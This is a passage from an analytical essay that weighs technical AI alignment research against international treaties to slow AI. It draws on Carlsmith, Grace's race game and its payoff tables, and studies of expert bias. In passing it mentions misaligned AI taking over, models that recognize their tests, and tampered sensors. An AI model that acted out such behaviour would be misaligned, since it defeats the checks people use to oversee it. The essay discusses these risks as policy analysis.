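Weinberg also thought it was relatively easy to tell whether a new device was feasible, and to make it work once engineers understood the science. His own forecasts are a reason for caution. He had "little doubt" that within ten to twenty years huge nuclear-powered plants would be desalinating seawater on many dry coasts. Desalination spread, but very few plants use reactors. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) describes him as guarded when writing for social scientists and optimistic when speaking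 to engineering graduates.

### Which problems suit a technological fix?

In a 2008 *Nature* article, "Three rules for technological fixes", Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University tried to answer this question by comparing vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have worked hard on both. Vaccines prevent disease reliably, even in an American health system that Sarewitz and Nelson considered notoriously dysfunctional. But they found no compelling evidence that reading instruction had become more effective over a century.

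Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules. The technology itself must largely solve the problem, as a vaccine does. People must be able to judge its effects by criteria that few dispute. Research should improve a standardized technical core that already exists. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, reports that Sarewitz and Nelson applied these rules to climate change and concluded that research on capturing carbon dioxide from the air was a better bet than research on low-carbon energy.

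Alignment work on current models meets these rules fairly well. Once a developer has trained a model to behave well, it keeps that behavior wherever it is used, unless someone retrains it. Benchmarks can show whether a narrow fault such as sycophancy has become rarer. Developers also share a technical core in RLHF and related training methods.

Aligning superintelligence meets Sarewitz and Nelson's rules much less well. Researchers have no theory that predicts a system's aims from its training and no agreed test for a system too capable for people to check. If RLHF fails at that level, as Aschenbrenner expects, the existing technical core may also be the wrong one to improve. Sarewitz and Nelson advised backers of a program that does not meet the rules to describe it as exploration that could succeed only in the long term, with "a significant chance of failure".

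Failing the rules does not prove that a project will fail. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, point out that Volta invented the electric battery without a body of theory to draw on or a standardized core to improve. They use the rules to screen out unpromising technologies. In their formal version, a technology that completely fails any one rule scores zero, however well it does on the others. On that strict reading, the lack of an agreed test for superintelligence would be enough to screen out attempts to align it.

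Treaties also do badly by Sarewitz and Nelson's rules, because a treaty has no effect unless officials, inspectors and companies carry it out year after year. Sarewitz and Nelson thought progress was much harder when knowledge had to work through training, incentives and public policy. But some verification tools meet the rules quite well. A chip that stops after a set number of calculations does the same job in any data center, and a tester can easily see whether it stopped. So the rules favor technical work on verification as well as alignment work on current models, but they give little support for confidence about superintelligence.

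### Fewer people have to agree

A few researchers with rented chips can test an alignment method without anyone's permission, but a worldwide halt to AI development would need the cooperation of at least the United States and China. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls such restraint "an especially political problem" because it depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. He works at Anthropic but wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

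Carlsmith also gives a more specific reason why rivals would struggle to agree. If a halt is meant to be temporary, or to let safe work continue, someone has to judge whether the next step is safe. Inside one country a neutral regulator can do this, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without building any. In an agreement between rivals, inspectors might need to see the most sensitive details of an American project. American officials would assume that an inspector from China, or one secretly working for China, would pass those details on. The leak could help any secret project that had evaded the agreement, which would shorten the time the halt could safely last.

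The best reply is that inventing a safe method is only part of the alignment route. Developers must also use it, and a single reckless developer might be enough for a disaster. How hard it is to get them to use it depends on what they must give up. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a similar hope in climate policy, that if clean technology becomes cheaper than dirty fuel, every country will want it and diplomats won't have to negotiate who bears the burden. RLHF spread in roughly this way, because it made models more useful as well as better behaved. But a method that required a company to give up half its computing power, or wait six months while its rivals kept going, would be like clean energy that costs more than coal. Companies would need some assurance about what their rivals would do before they adopted it, and providing that assurance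 requires coordination.

Some parts of coordination also need the consent of only a few people. Carlsmith notes that a company with a lead can use it to work on safety, and that a company can leave the race and still publish safety research. He is comparatively optimistic about regulation within one country, where a government already has the power to bind every company.

Alignment research needs few people, which is a good reason to expect more from one additional alignment researcher than from one additional treaty campaigner, at least while the work is still research. It doesn't show that the whole alignment route needs less agreement than the treaty route, unless the eventual method takes few resources to use.

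### Quicker feedback

Chen and colleagues' automated researchers lost about half an hour on a bad idea, whereas a diplomat may wait ten years to learn whether an inspection clause works. People usually improve faster when they find out quickly that they were wrong, which is a fair reason to expect more progress from a year of alignment research than from a year of diplomacy.

Ngo, who defends alignment research against people who call it hopeless, has also questioned how far this argument applies. He wrote that alignment is much harder to speed up than renewable energy because its measures of success are less clear, money is less of a bottleneck, and the target moves much faster. The quick scores also come from questions about current models, so they don't show whether a method will work on a system that can recognize its tests.

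Politics offers more feedback than this comparison suggests. Pollsters can find out in days whether support for slowing AI collapses when people hear the opposing arguments. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, Nvidia soon produced the A800, a modified chip that fell just inside the limits. Regulators thus learned within months how a company would respond to a threshold, though they didn't close the gap until 2023.

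Alignment research still has the advantage, because a laboratory can run many experiments in the time it takes to change one export rule. But part of this advantage exists because few people have tried to run political experiments.

### Problems that looked hopeless

Ngo argues mainly from history, which he says is "full of cases" in which people badly underestimated how fast scientific knowledge would grow and what it could solve. He suspects that people will look back on the promotion of bed nets against malaria as a distraction from vaccines and gene drives, though he admits he doesn't know the details of either well. He worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and disclosed it in the post after a reader suggested doing so.

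A reader replied that researchers are working on AI capability and alignment at the same time, and that everyone dies if the capability work succeeds first. The reader thought capability was the easier problem, and asked why the prospect of surprisingly fast research should inspire hope rather than dread. Ngo answered that nobody knows which problem is easier. He imagined Lord Kelvin, Einstein and others ranking flight, nuclear energy or feeding the world as harder than some other problem, a few years before people achieved each of them.

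Another reader pointed out that the two kinds of surprise differ in their consequences. Solving alignment early does no harm, but reaching dangerous capability before alignment is solved could be fatal. If nobody knows which is easier, pushing ahead with capability is needlessly risky. Ngo said he wasn't disputing this, only the claim to know which problem is easier.

His history is a good reply to people who say that alignment cannot be solved, but it is less useful for showing that alignment is likelier than coordination. People remember the famous problems that science solved and tend to forget confident projects that failed, such as Weinberg's nuclear desalination plants. They have also been too pessimistic about politics, as Kennedy was about the spread of nuclear weapons. Carlsmith borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilized 60 to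 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. The example is better evidence of how much effort frightened governments can make than of whether rivals will accept limits on themselves.

The same optimism has to apply to diplomatic and technical problems. Diplomacy may still have a worse record than science, and the averages for security treaties give some support to this. But a comparison of their records has to include the scientific problems that remain unsolved.

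### AI could do more of the research than the diplomacy

Carlsmith points out that AI labor is probably easier to use on alignment than on politics. Millions of copies of a good automated researcher could run experiments day and night. Automated diplomats could draft clauses, but the same few leaders would still have to want an agreement. If AI soon does much of the world's research, alignment's advantage over coordination should grow.

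Carlsmith answers his own point by noting that AI could change politics as well. For example, it might produce new ways of monitoring chips, or make its dangers so plain that leaders become willing to act. He doesn't claim that this would make a halt likely, but he calls it a source of variance in what becomes possible.

Automation would also speed up the wrong kinds of research. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If a leading developer paused, a cheat with a tenth of its computing power would need about 3.3 halvings to catch up:

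log₂(10) × 8 ≈ 27 months.

With a hundredth of the computing power, the cheat would need about four and a half years. Carlsmith expects a halt to slow this progress, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments, but automated research could speed it up. Faster progress would make a halt harder to maintain and, without a halt, would leave less time for alignment.

I think this is one of the better reasons to expect more from alignment research, because it is based on a real difference between the two kinds of work. It depends on automated researchers that people can trust, and so far the evidence that they can be trusted comes mostly from faults that someone had already defined. It also depends on developers giving them enough time and computing power, which is one of the main reasons Carlsmith wants the ability to slow down.

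### Too little time for a treaty

The pandemic agreement took governments more than three years. If dangerous AI systems are only a few years away, a treaty may not arrive in time.

Alignment research, like coordination, has to succeed before dangerous systems arrive, and OpenAI's alignment team, which had a four-year goal, lasted less than one year. But coordination can also delay those systems. If they would otherwise arrive in five years and alignment needs seven, research alone would fail. An agreement that takes four years to reach and then holds for three would delay them until year eight, which gives alignment research enough time. An agreement that takes six years to reach would come too late.

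Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years by restricting computing power, and he considers those years the most valuable for alignment research. He doubts a halt could last for decades. Negotiations also vary widely in length. In 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text of a partial nuclear test ban in under two weeks, after years of failed talks.

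Short deadlines lower the odds of a worldwide treaty, especially one negotiated from scratch. They matter less for national rules or an agreement among a few companies. Anyone who makes this argument should assume the same deadline when estimating the odds that alignment research succeeds.

### When a failed campaign does harm

Some of the most serious objections to slowing AI are about what would happen if the attempt went badly. They can justify requiring more confidence before trying, but they aren't evidence that an attempt would fail, so they don't make coordination less tractable.

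Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, worries that a pause would create an overhang, which is potential that builds up during the pause and becomes available all at once. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while developers held back from training larger models. If better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed for a given task every eight months, that requirement would halve six times during a four-year pause, and developers could then do 2⁶ = 64 times as much with the same chips. Shah thinks an overhang would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over.

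Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defended that work with a similar argument, saying that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that progress speeds up further progress, so a small acceleration now brings the deadline for alignment forward by much more. Regulators could also reduce the overhang from a halt by lowering the limit on computing power as algorithms improve and, as Carlsmith recommends, lifting restrictions in stages. The overhang is therefore a strong objection to a halt that might collapse suddenly, but a weaker one if governments can relax the halt gradually.

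Shah also fears that restrictions would fall mainly on careful developers. If the public demanded limits on companies building AGI, those limits might apply to companies with safety teams but not to those that claim to be building powerful tools. Scott Alexander similarly warns about losing the lead to less careful countries. In a 2022 essay, also released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he observed that two of the largest safety teams worked inside two of the leading AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, and compared this to Greenpeace and Exxon attending the same parties. Campaigning against the companies could cause the safety teams to lose their access to them.

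But in setting out the case for regulation, Alexander also noted that European rules on genetically modified crops and American rules on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. Anyone who fears that regulation will cripple careful AI companies must believe that regulation can slow AI. Their worry is about who would slow down, and better-designed rules might address that.

Carlsmith worries most that enforcing a halt could concentrate dangerous power in one country or coalition. He also weighs the downside of waiting, since safe superintelligence might reduce other risks. He assumes that about 0.75 percent of people die each year and that non-AI threats carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of existential catastrophe. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence removed both, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and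 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size is quite achievable for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

A fair comparison also has to count the harm that technical research can do, such as RLHF's part in making ChatGPT possible.

### Who is suited to the work

Shah gave another reason, which he described as specific to him. He has limited resources, and he thinks he can use them better on good alignment techniques than on trying to stop AGI. Many machine-learning researchers could truthfully say the same. This is a good reason for choosing a job, but a trade lawyer with the same beliefs about AI could reasonably make the opposite choice.

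Ngo makes a related argument about the safety community as a whole. He fears that it could become like the environmental movement, alienating capable researchers and obstructing useful work. A community focused on the technical details, he argues, would attract people who could later work for regulators. He admits that he exaggerated both pictures. A reader imagined the reverse, with a technical community that achieves too little too slowly and a political movement that builds broad coalitions and moves hundreds of billions of dollars into clean technology.

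Weinberg's case for technological fixes also rested partly on who was available to work on them. He called it unfortunate that the government's most readily available resource, its great laboratories, was "technologically, not socially oriented", but he still wanted those laboratories to work on social problems. Engineers who doubt their talent for diplomacy could similarly help coordination by building tamper-resistant chips or finding ways to detect hidden training runs.

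## Does doubt about coordination depend on hope about alignment?

Governments and companies race because they want what the winner gets, which is worth much less if the winner's AI is likely to kill everyone. So a judgment about whether rivals would keep an agreement depends partly on a judgment about alignment, though people often estimate the odds of alignment and the odds of a treaty separately.

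### A race that might kill both sides

Grace explores this with a simple game. Two players each own things worth 10 units, and each decides whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. A player who builds while the other holds back takes the other's 10. But if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that the AI destroys everything and both players lose their 10. So *p* measures pessimism about aligning an AI built in a race.

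The average payoffs follow from these rules. If both players build, neither can take anything from the other, so each pays 1 and loses 10 with probability *p*. A lone builder pays 1, loses 10 with probability *p* and gains 10 otherwise, which gives

−1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 9 − 20*p*.

A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10, whether the result is a disaster or a win for the rival. If both hold back, nothing changes.

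| Your situation | Expected payoff | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 − 10*p* | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| You build alone | 9 − 20*p* | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| You hold back, the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rival holds back, building is better when *p* is below 0.45 (9 − 20*p* > 0), and if the rival builds, it is better when *p* is below 0.9 (−1 − 10*p* > −10).

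Below 0.45, each player does best by building, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of an arms race. Between 0.45 and 0.9, each player does best by matching the other. This is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each go after a rabbit if they expect the other to leave. Above 0.9, neither player should build.

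Grace works through the case where *p* is 0.5. Her figure for building alone is −1, as in the table, and she concludes that each player should do whatever the other does. She calls the numbers "made up", so 0.45 and 0.9 are not real-world estimates. The game shows that the same two rivals can face quite different incentives depending on how dangerous they think the AI is.

A low *p* doesn't always favor racing either. In a more detailed model, Grace gives unaligned AI only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends everything on speed, and a player who spends everything on safety has no chance of winning the race. The player should still choose safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's AI safer. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and this result depends on the rival using the player's safety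 research.

### What a pessimist cannot assume

Suppose a researcher thinks that a race has a 95 percent chance of killing everyone and that treaties are hopeless because rivals will always race. In this game, a rival who shares that estimate is worse off building, whatever the other side does. So the logic of an arms race can't explain why well-informed rivals would race anyway.

Grace compares this situation to eating sand. The whole world coordinates on eating very little sand without a treaty, because almost nobody wants to eat it. If AI were that bad for the people who built it, spreading good information might be most of the coordination needed, though she notes that some people would still be irrational or have unusual values.

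Someone who is hopeful about alignment doesn't have this problem. If *p* is 0.05, a lone builder expects to gain 8, so it makes sense to expect cheating. Hope about alignment is therefore quite consistent with doubt about treaties. Doubt about both, the position the speakers reach in Grace's imagined conversation, is harder to defend.

In the middle range, doubt about treaties can be reasonable because each player has to guess what the other will do. If the rival builds with probability *r*, the advantage of building over holding back is

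*r*(9 − 10*p*) + (1 − *r*)(9 − 20*p*) = 9 − 20*p* + 10*pr*.

When *p* is 0.5, this is positive once *r* is above 0.2, so building is justified if the chance that the rival is cheating seems higher than 20 percent. When *p* is 0.8, that chance has to be above 87.5 percent. An agreement can therefore survive much more mistrust if both sides are very afraid of the AI. Inspections that would catch almost any cheating, which some skeptics insist on, matter most when alignment looks fairly easy.

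### If extinction is worse than defeat

The game's least plausible assumption is that extinction is no worse than being conquered. Suppose instead that extinction is a loss of 100 and conquest is still a loss of 10. A lone builder's expected payoff is then 9 − 110*p*, so building alone is worthwhile only if *p* is below about 0.08. The upper threshold stays at 0.9, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the risk of extinction. Matching the other player is now the best policy for any *p* between about 0.08 and 0.9. Trust also becomes easier, because with *p* at 0.5 a player should build only if the chance that the rival is building is above 92 percent.

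A philosophy teacher makes a similar argument in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, replying partly to Hunter Ash, who rejects most worries about AI safety. Ash had argued that nuclear deterrence is a bad model for AI because a country that holds back cannot retaliate once a rival has built an aligned superintelligence. He thought mutual restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". The teacher answers that restraint can be stable whenever the chance of doom is above

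*W* / (*W* + *D*),

where *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad doom would be. Ash's 50 percent is right only if the two are equal. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Grace's game fits the formula, since a lone builder there ends up with either 9 or −11, and 9/(9 + 11) is 0.45. The teacher claims only that self-interest would allow an agreement, and leaves aside the politics of getting one.

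In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent and ask how bad the catastrophe would have to be for states to pause. In their model, pausing makes a state's AI safe but slows it down. Their formulas imply that two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race would both prefer a joint pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, at the lower of their two settings for technological uncertainty. Each would pause even if its rival kept racing once catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad. A state that is behind must fear catastrophe more before it will join a pause, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before it is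 safe, and the paper's conclusion supports that campaign.

Carlsmith gets a stag hunt by assuming different numbers: a 50 percent chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You then have a reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if it isn't, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points. The benefit of holding back therefore depends on what the extra time achieves. Someone who expects careful development to be almost as deadly as a race has less reason to want a pause that ends in building superintelligence, though they still have a reason to want nobody to build it.

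### Leaders may not share the pessimist's estimate

The pessimist's best reply is that governments act on the payoffs they perceive. Yudkowsky's critic on LessWrong thinks that a race would probably be a disaster for everyone, as a nuclear war would be, but that governments see a contest they could win. If a researcher puts *p* at 0.95 and the leaders put it at 0.1, the leaders expect to gain 7 by building alone. The researcher can then despair of both alignment and treaties without contradiction.

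The situation could be worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would at least like an agreement that bound everyone. Carlsmith points out that an actor who doesn't believe in the danger might race regardless of what others do, and might not want everyone to slow down. Grace's game leaves this possibility out because its AI only moves wealth from one player to the other. A president who expects AI to cure diseases and make the country rich, with little risk, would give up a lot by agreeing to a halt. Trump's opposition to global AI rules at the November summit is consistent with that view.

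Grace accepts part of this reply. She says it doesn't necessarily make sense to hold back and hope if you know your opponent is wrong about the game and racing anyway. She would combine restraint with talking to the opponent.

But the reply moves the argument from geopolitics to persuasion, because the pessimist now has to show that leaders will keep underestimating the danger. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk, two of the people closest to the race, have already put the risk at 10 percent or more. By the teacher's formula, that makes restraint stable if doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of AI is spreading, and cite public letters, opinion polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. This evidence shows that governments are willing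 to express concern and set up safety institutes, but not that any of them thinks the risk outweighs the prize.

Pessimists can also say that persuasion will come too late, or that one unpersuaded rival is enough to prevent cooperation. These worries are reasonable, but they differ from the claim that the race itself makes cooperation irrational.

### Does a small lead change the game?

Aschenbrenner would probably say that these games understate the value of a small head start, which he thinks could be decisive.

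Grace's game already gives a lone builder everything the other player owns, so a decisive lead doesn't by itself move the thresholds. Speed still matters, because each side would have more reason to suspect the other if a rival could break an agreement and win before anyone noticed. His argument is strong in the middle range, where a 20 percent suspicion can be enough. It fails above the upper threshold, because a player who expects the AI to kill everyone gains nothing by building it first.

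A fast race would probably also raise *p*. A short lead is most likely to be decisive if AI systems rapidly improve themselves, which would leave people little time to check whether each new system was aligned, as Aschenbrenner himself warns. So someone who argues that a small lead would be decisive should also expect the winner's AI to be more dangerous, which makes winning less attractive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, develop these points most fully. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. Only the order of these numbers is meant to matter. They then lower the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1, on the grounds that racing would increase risks including war, misuse and loss of control. With only that change, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma,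 because racing gives a side 4 rather than 3 if its rival doesn't race, and 1 rather than 0 if its rival does.

They then lower that 4 to 3, because a lead might not bring domination. AI may improve gradually enough that a country slightly behind could still defend itself. Rivals could also sabotage data centers or steal the leader's models, since AI companies' security is not yet good enough to stop a determined state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a related objection to Aschenbrenner, that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. A rival that believes a small lead is decisive has a reason to attack before the leader reaches superintelligence.

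Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could reduce the risks further. This produces a stag hunt. But the higher payoff assumes that cooperation would work well once countries chose it, which is much of what skeptics doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, and argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race. Carlsmith similarly warns that expecting the other side to defect can be self-fulfilling.

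Their paper also shows that hope about alignment depends on hope about coordination. A test for dangerous abilities is useful only if the developer can stop when a model fails it. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next arrives. Someone who thinks a race is inevitable should therefore be less hopeful about alignment than someone who expects developers to have time.

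### What each side has to claim

A researcher who has no hope for either alignment or coordination can't defend that view just by pointing to arms races. They have to argue that important leaders will keep believing AI is much safer than it is, that those leaders will accept the risk for some other reason, or that fear will be strong enough to make restraint attractive but too weak to overcome mistrust.

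A researcher who trusts alignment but doubts treaties has to say that an AI built in a race will probably be safe, which is a stronger claim than that people could align it given enough time. If alignment turns out to be harder than the researcher thought, and leaders learn this too, the researcher should become more hopeful about treaties.

Treaty supporters have to say that leaders can become frightened enough to stop, and that the agreement will hold if they become less frightened. This is a problem for a halt meant to give alignment researchers time. If their work lowered *p* from 0.6 to 0.3 in Grace's game, a lone builder's expected payoff would rise from −3 to 3. This partial success would make cheating worthwhile while building was still unsafe, so the treaty would need an expected penalty of more than 3 units to deter it.

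## Do training, pay and careers shape these judgments?

Nobody knows how hard alignment will be or how frightened leaders will become, so researchers have to guess how feasible alignment and coordination are. Critics suspect that researchers guess in whatever direction suits their training, friends or employer. These explanations are easy to think of but hard to check, and some predict opposite things. For example, experts might judge their own field too favorably because they depend on it, or judge it harshly because they know its problems.

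### Who enters the field

Alignment research attracts mostly men with technical backgrounds. In AE Studio's 2024 survey, men outnumbered women almost nine to one among alignment researchers. Among 719 applicants to MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers, men were most overrepresented in the group interested in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and women in the group interested in AI governance. MATS staff thought this might reflect what men and women study at university, since roughly 80 percent of people in software engineering and physics are men, while about 60 percent of people in the humanities are women.

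One survey respondent complained that the field consists mostly of computer scientists "who don't know much about human nature". That may be true, but these figures help explain only what people choose to work on. A physicist could choose interpretability and still expect governments to agree on a treaty. The same survey found broad support for slowing AI, which suggests that a technical education doesn't stop most researchers from supporting the idea.

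### How experts judge their own area

The best evidence on whether experts favor their own field comes from medicine. The economist Danielle Li studied the committees of scientists that judge grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), to see whether reviewers who worked close to an applicant's topic judged better or worse. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she counted reviewers as close if they had cited the applicant's work, and measured a project's quality by how often other scientists later cited it.

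Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, concluded that reviewers are better at identifying strong projects in their own area but also favor that area. She estimated that excluding such reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3 percent. If alignment researchers are similar, a funder should listen to them about alignment but expect them to overrate it somewhat.

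*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite bias, with reviewers giving lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The experiment was a grant competition at an American medical school, in which 142 of the school's researchers each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. The closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant reviewers did, which is large compared with the typical spread of 1.7 points once the researchers had allowed for differences between proposals and between reviewers.

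Boudreau and colleagues found patterns that self-interest didn't explain. They think experts notice more flaws in work they understand. The two results are compatible, because NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading and the medical school's reviewers did not. An expert may see more problems in a proposal close to their own field and still want a colleague to get the money.

Something like the second result may be happening in AI. If Wei Dai's impression in 2019 was right, technical and governance researchers each expected more from the other's field than from their own, the reverse of the attitude Grace describes. One defender of alignment research says that researchers at the edge of knowledge always feel confused and frustrated, so their pessimism is weak evidence that a solution is far away. By that reasoning, diplomats' complaints about how hard it is to negotiate would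 also be weak evidence that an agreement is far away.

The experiment also suggests why people might dismiss a halt. Reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, which combined topics in ways rarely or never seen in the medical literature. A worldwide halt to a profitable technology would be very unusual, and reviewers used to more ordinary policies might rate it lower for that reason. But Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals are in fact weaker, and aligning a superintelligence would be at least as unusual as a halt. Both studies also covered only medicine, so neither tested how scientists compare a laboratory project with a treaty.

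### People who do the work and people who watch

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In an early study, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The students who finished had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could.

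In a later experiment, students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment, and other students predicted it for them. The students doing the work expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. The onlookers predicted 8.5 days, which was too pessimistic and no more accurate. Almost half of the onlookers mentioned how long the person's earlier assignments had taken, while only about 2 percent of the students doing the work mentioned their own.

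If whole fields behave like this, alignment researchers will be too optimistic about alignment and too pessimistic about treaties, and treaty campaigners will make the reverse mistakes. The double standard that Grace complains about could therefore come from being inside one project and outside the other, even if salaries play no part.

The analogy has a serious weakness, because the students were predicting when they would finish work that was certainly possible, and nobody knows whether alignment or a worldwide halt can be achieved in time. The finding is most relevant to deadlines, such as OpenAI's four-year target. Buehler and colleagues also found that students who finished late blamed circumstances that were unlikely to recur. Supporters of alignment can say that OpenAI's team failed because it never got its computing power, and supporters of treaties can say that the pandemic agreement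 was weak because the United States left the talks. Both explanations may be right, but anyone who accepts one should be equally willing to consider the other.

### Who stays in the field

A field can become more hopeful without anyone changing their mind if the doubters leave. Dai knew of at least one person who quit an AI safety organization partly because they had decided that safe and competitive AI was too hard to achieve, at least with that organization's approach. Another person told him privately that they had little idea how their research would eventually contribute to such an AI, but as far as Dai knew, they had never said so publicly. He also thought that most safety researchers don't consider it part of their job to produce evidence that the problem is hard.

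A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a field has 50 hopeful researchers and 50 doubtful ones, and each year 5 percent of the hopeful and 25 percent of the doubtful leave. After three years, about 43 hopeful researchers and 21 doubtful ones remain. A survey would find that 67 percent of the field was hopeful, up from 50 percent, even though researchers had learned nothing about alignment.

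The real numbers are unknown. Some people leave for the opposite reason, as Garriga-Alonso did when he decided alignment was going well. The people who remain may therefore be those who think the problem is hard but not hopeless, which would fit AE Studio's results.

Selection can also happen within the field. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critical essay from a forum for alignment researchers, blames the field's focus on easy problems partly on selection for people who work on them. In one of its stories, the boss of an AI company adopts a researcher's safety model as official policy and goes on racing. The company ends up using a version even friendlier to racing than the original. The essay also describes newcomers drifting toward easier problems. One of them, Carol, starts by trying to get an AI to reveal what it knows, then runs into the deep difficulty that the sensors people rely on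 could be tampered with.

These characters are invented, so they illustrate a suspicion without confirming it. If the suspicion is right, steady progress in published research could make the whole problem look easier than it is, because researchers would be publishing on the parts they can solve.

### Pay, funding and friends

One argument is that pay may bias judgments about alignment, because someone who believes that ordinary machine-learning methods will solve it can take an interesting, well-paid and respected job at an AI company without feeling guilty. In one online discussion, a participant said that if he knew nothing else about a person with this belief, he would suspect that they held it mostly out of convenience. He admitted that he couldn't be sure and that he knew more about corporate behavior than about the technical question.

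The other participant called this selective cynicism. He had heard the same argument made against theoretical alignment research, that its supporters get to enjoy nonprofit research jobs and avoid the hard competition of mainstream machine learning. He found it unconvincing in both cases.

Pay could also affect what people believe about treaties. An employee with shares in an AI company would probably lose money in a halt, and it is more comfortable to think a halt is impossible than to think it is possible and oppose it. But some employees have acted against this apparent financial interest, including those who signed the 2026 letter asking for coordination. About 80 percent of AE Studio's alignment respondents were receiving funding for their work, so people can evidently earn a living from alignment and still want a slowdown. However, a charity grant, unlike company shares, doesn't lose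 value when AI companies do.

Funding for technical work may far exceed funding for policy. One forum comment puts the ratio at 10 to 50 times, a range so wide that it can only be a rough guess. The ratio depends heavily on whether one counts safety teams inside AI companies, whose budgets can be unclear even to their own members, as with the computing power OpenAI promised its safety team. Even an accurate ratio would not prove bias, because experiments need expensive chips and drafting a treaty does not. Funders may also have judged technical work more promising before they funded it.

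But the way funding is distributed can mislead people about what their colleagues think. AE Studio also surveyed about 250 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and supplies much of the money for AI safety. They rated global health, animal welfare and research on how to give effectively as the most promising causes, but predicted that other members would choose AI risk and existential risk. The movement's spending matched these predictions more closely than it matched the members' own opinions. If the same thing happens within AI safety, many researchers might privately take treaties seriously but assume, from where the grants go, that everyone else thinks treaties are hopeless.

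Friendships are harder to classify. Scott Alexander worries that safety researchers would lose their friends in AI companies if they campaigned. This is partly an argument, since those friends help to get safety taken seriously, but Grace's summary of his view adds that the friendships are also lovely in themselves. Losing influence is a reason outsiders can assess, while not wanting a painful conversation with a friend is only a motive, and the same person can easily have both.

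### Grace's list of motives

Grace lists motives that she thinks people would be less willing to defend, and pay is not among them. Each motive either came up at least once in her conversations or seemed to her to be influencing people.

Some people hope that advanced AI will give them very long and happy lives. A delay of a few decades would matter little to future generations, but people alive now might die just before a cure for aging arrived. Others are grateful for technology and find it painful to side, even superficially, with Luddites. Some find building minds out of mathematics so deep that they struggle to feel they shouldn't take part. These motives would make people want AI soon, but they don't directly explain why anyone would call a treaty unworkable. A person influenced by them might still object that a treaty isn't feasible because that seems a more respectable objection.

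Two others concern feasibility more directly. Grace says that the idea of slowing AI makes people think of sabotage or terrorism, and she senses an assumption that holding back a technology would be radical and unheard-of. People who picture only extreme measures will naturally think slowing AI has no chance. She suggests more mundane measures, such as a journal that checks research results and records who found them first without publishing the details. The physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

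She doesn't claim to have measured any of this, and she isn't sure that the motives fully explain why safety researchers have thought so little about slowing AI. Her list is most useful for checking one's own judgment. Someone who rejects a treaty, for example, can ask whether they would still reject it if AI offered no hope of a longer life.

### Alfour's "Spectre"

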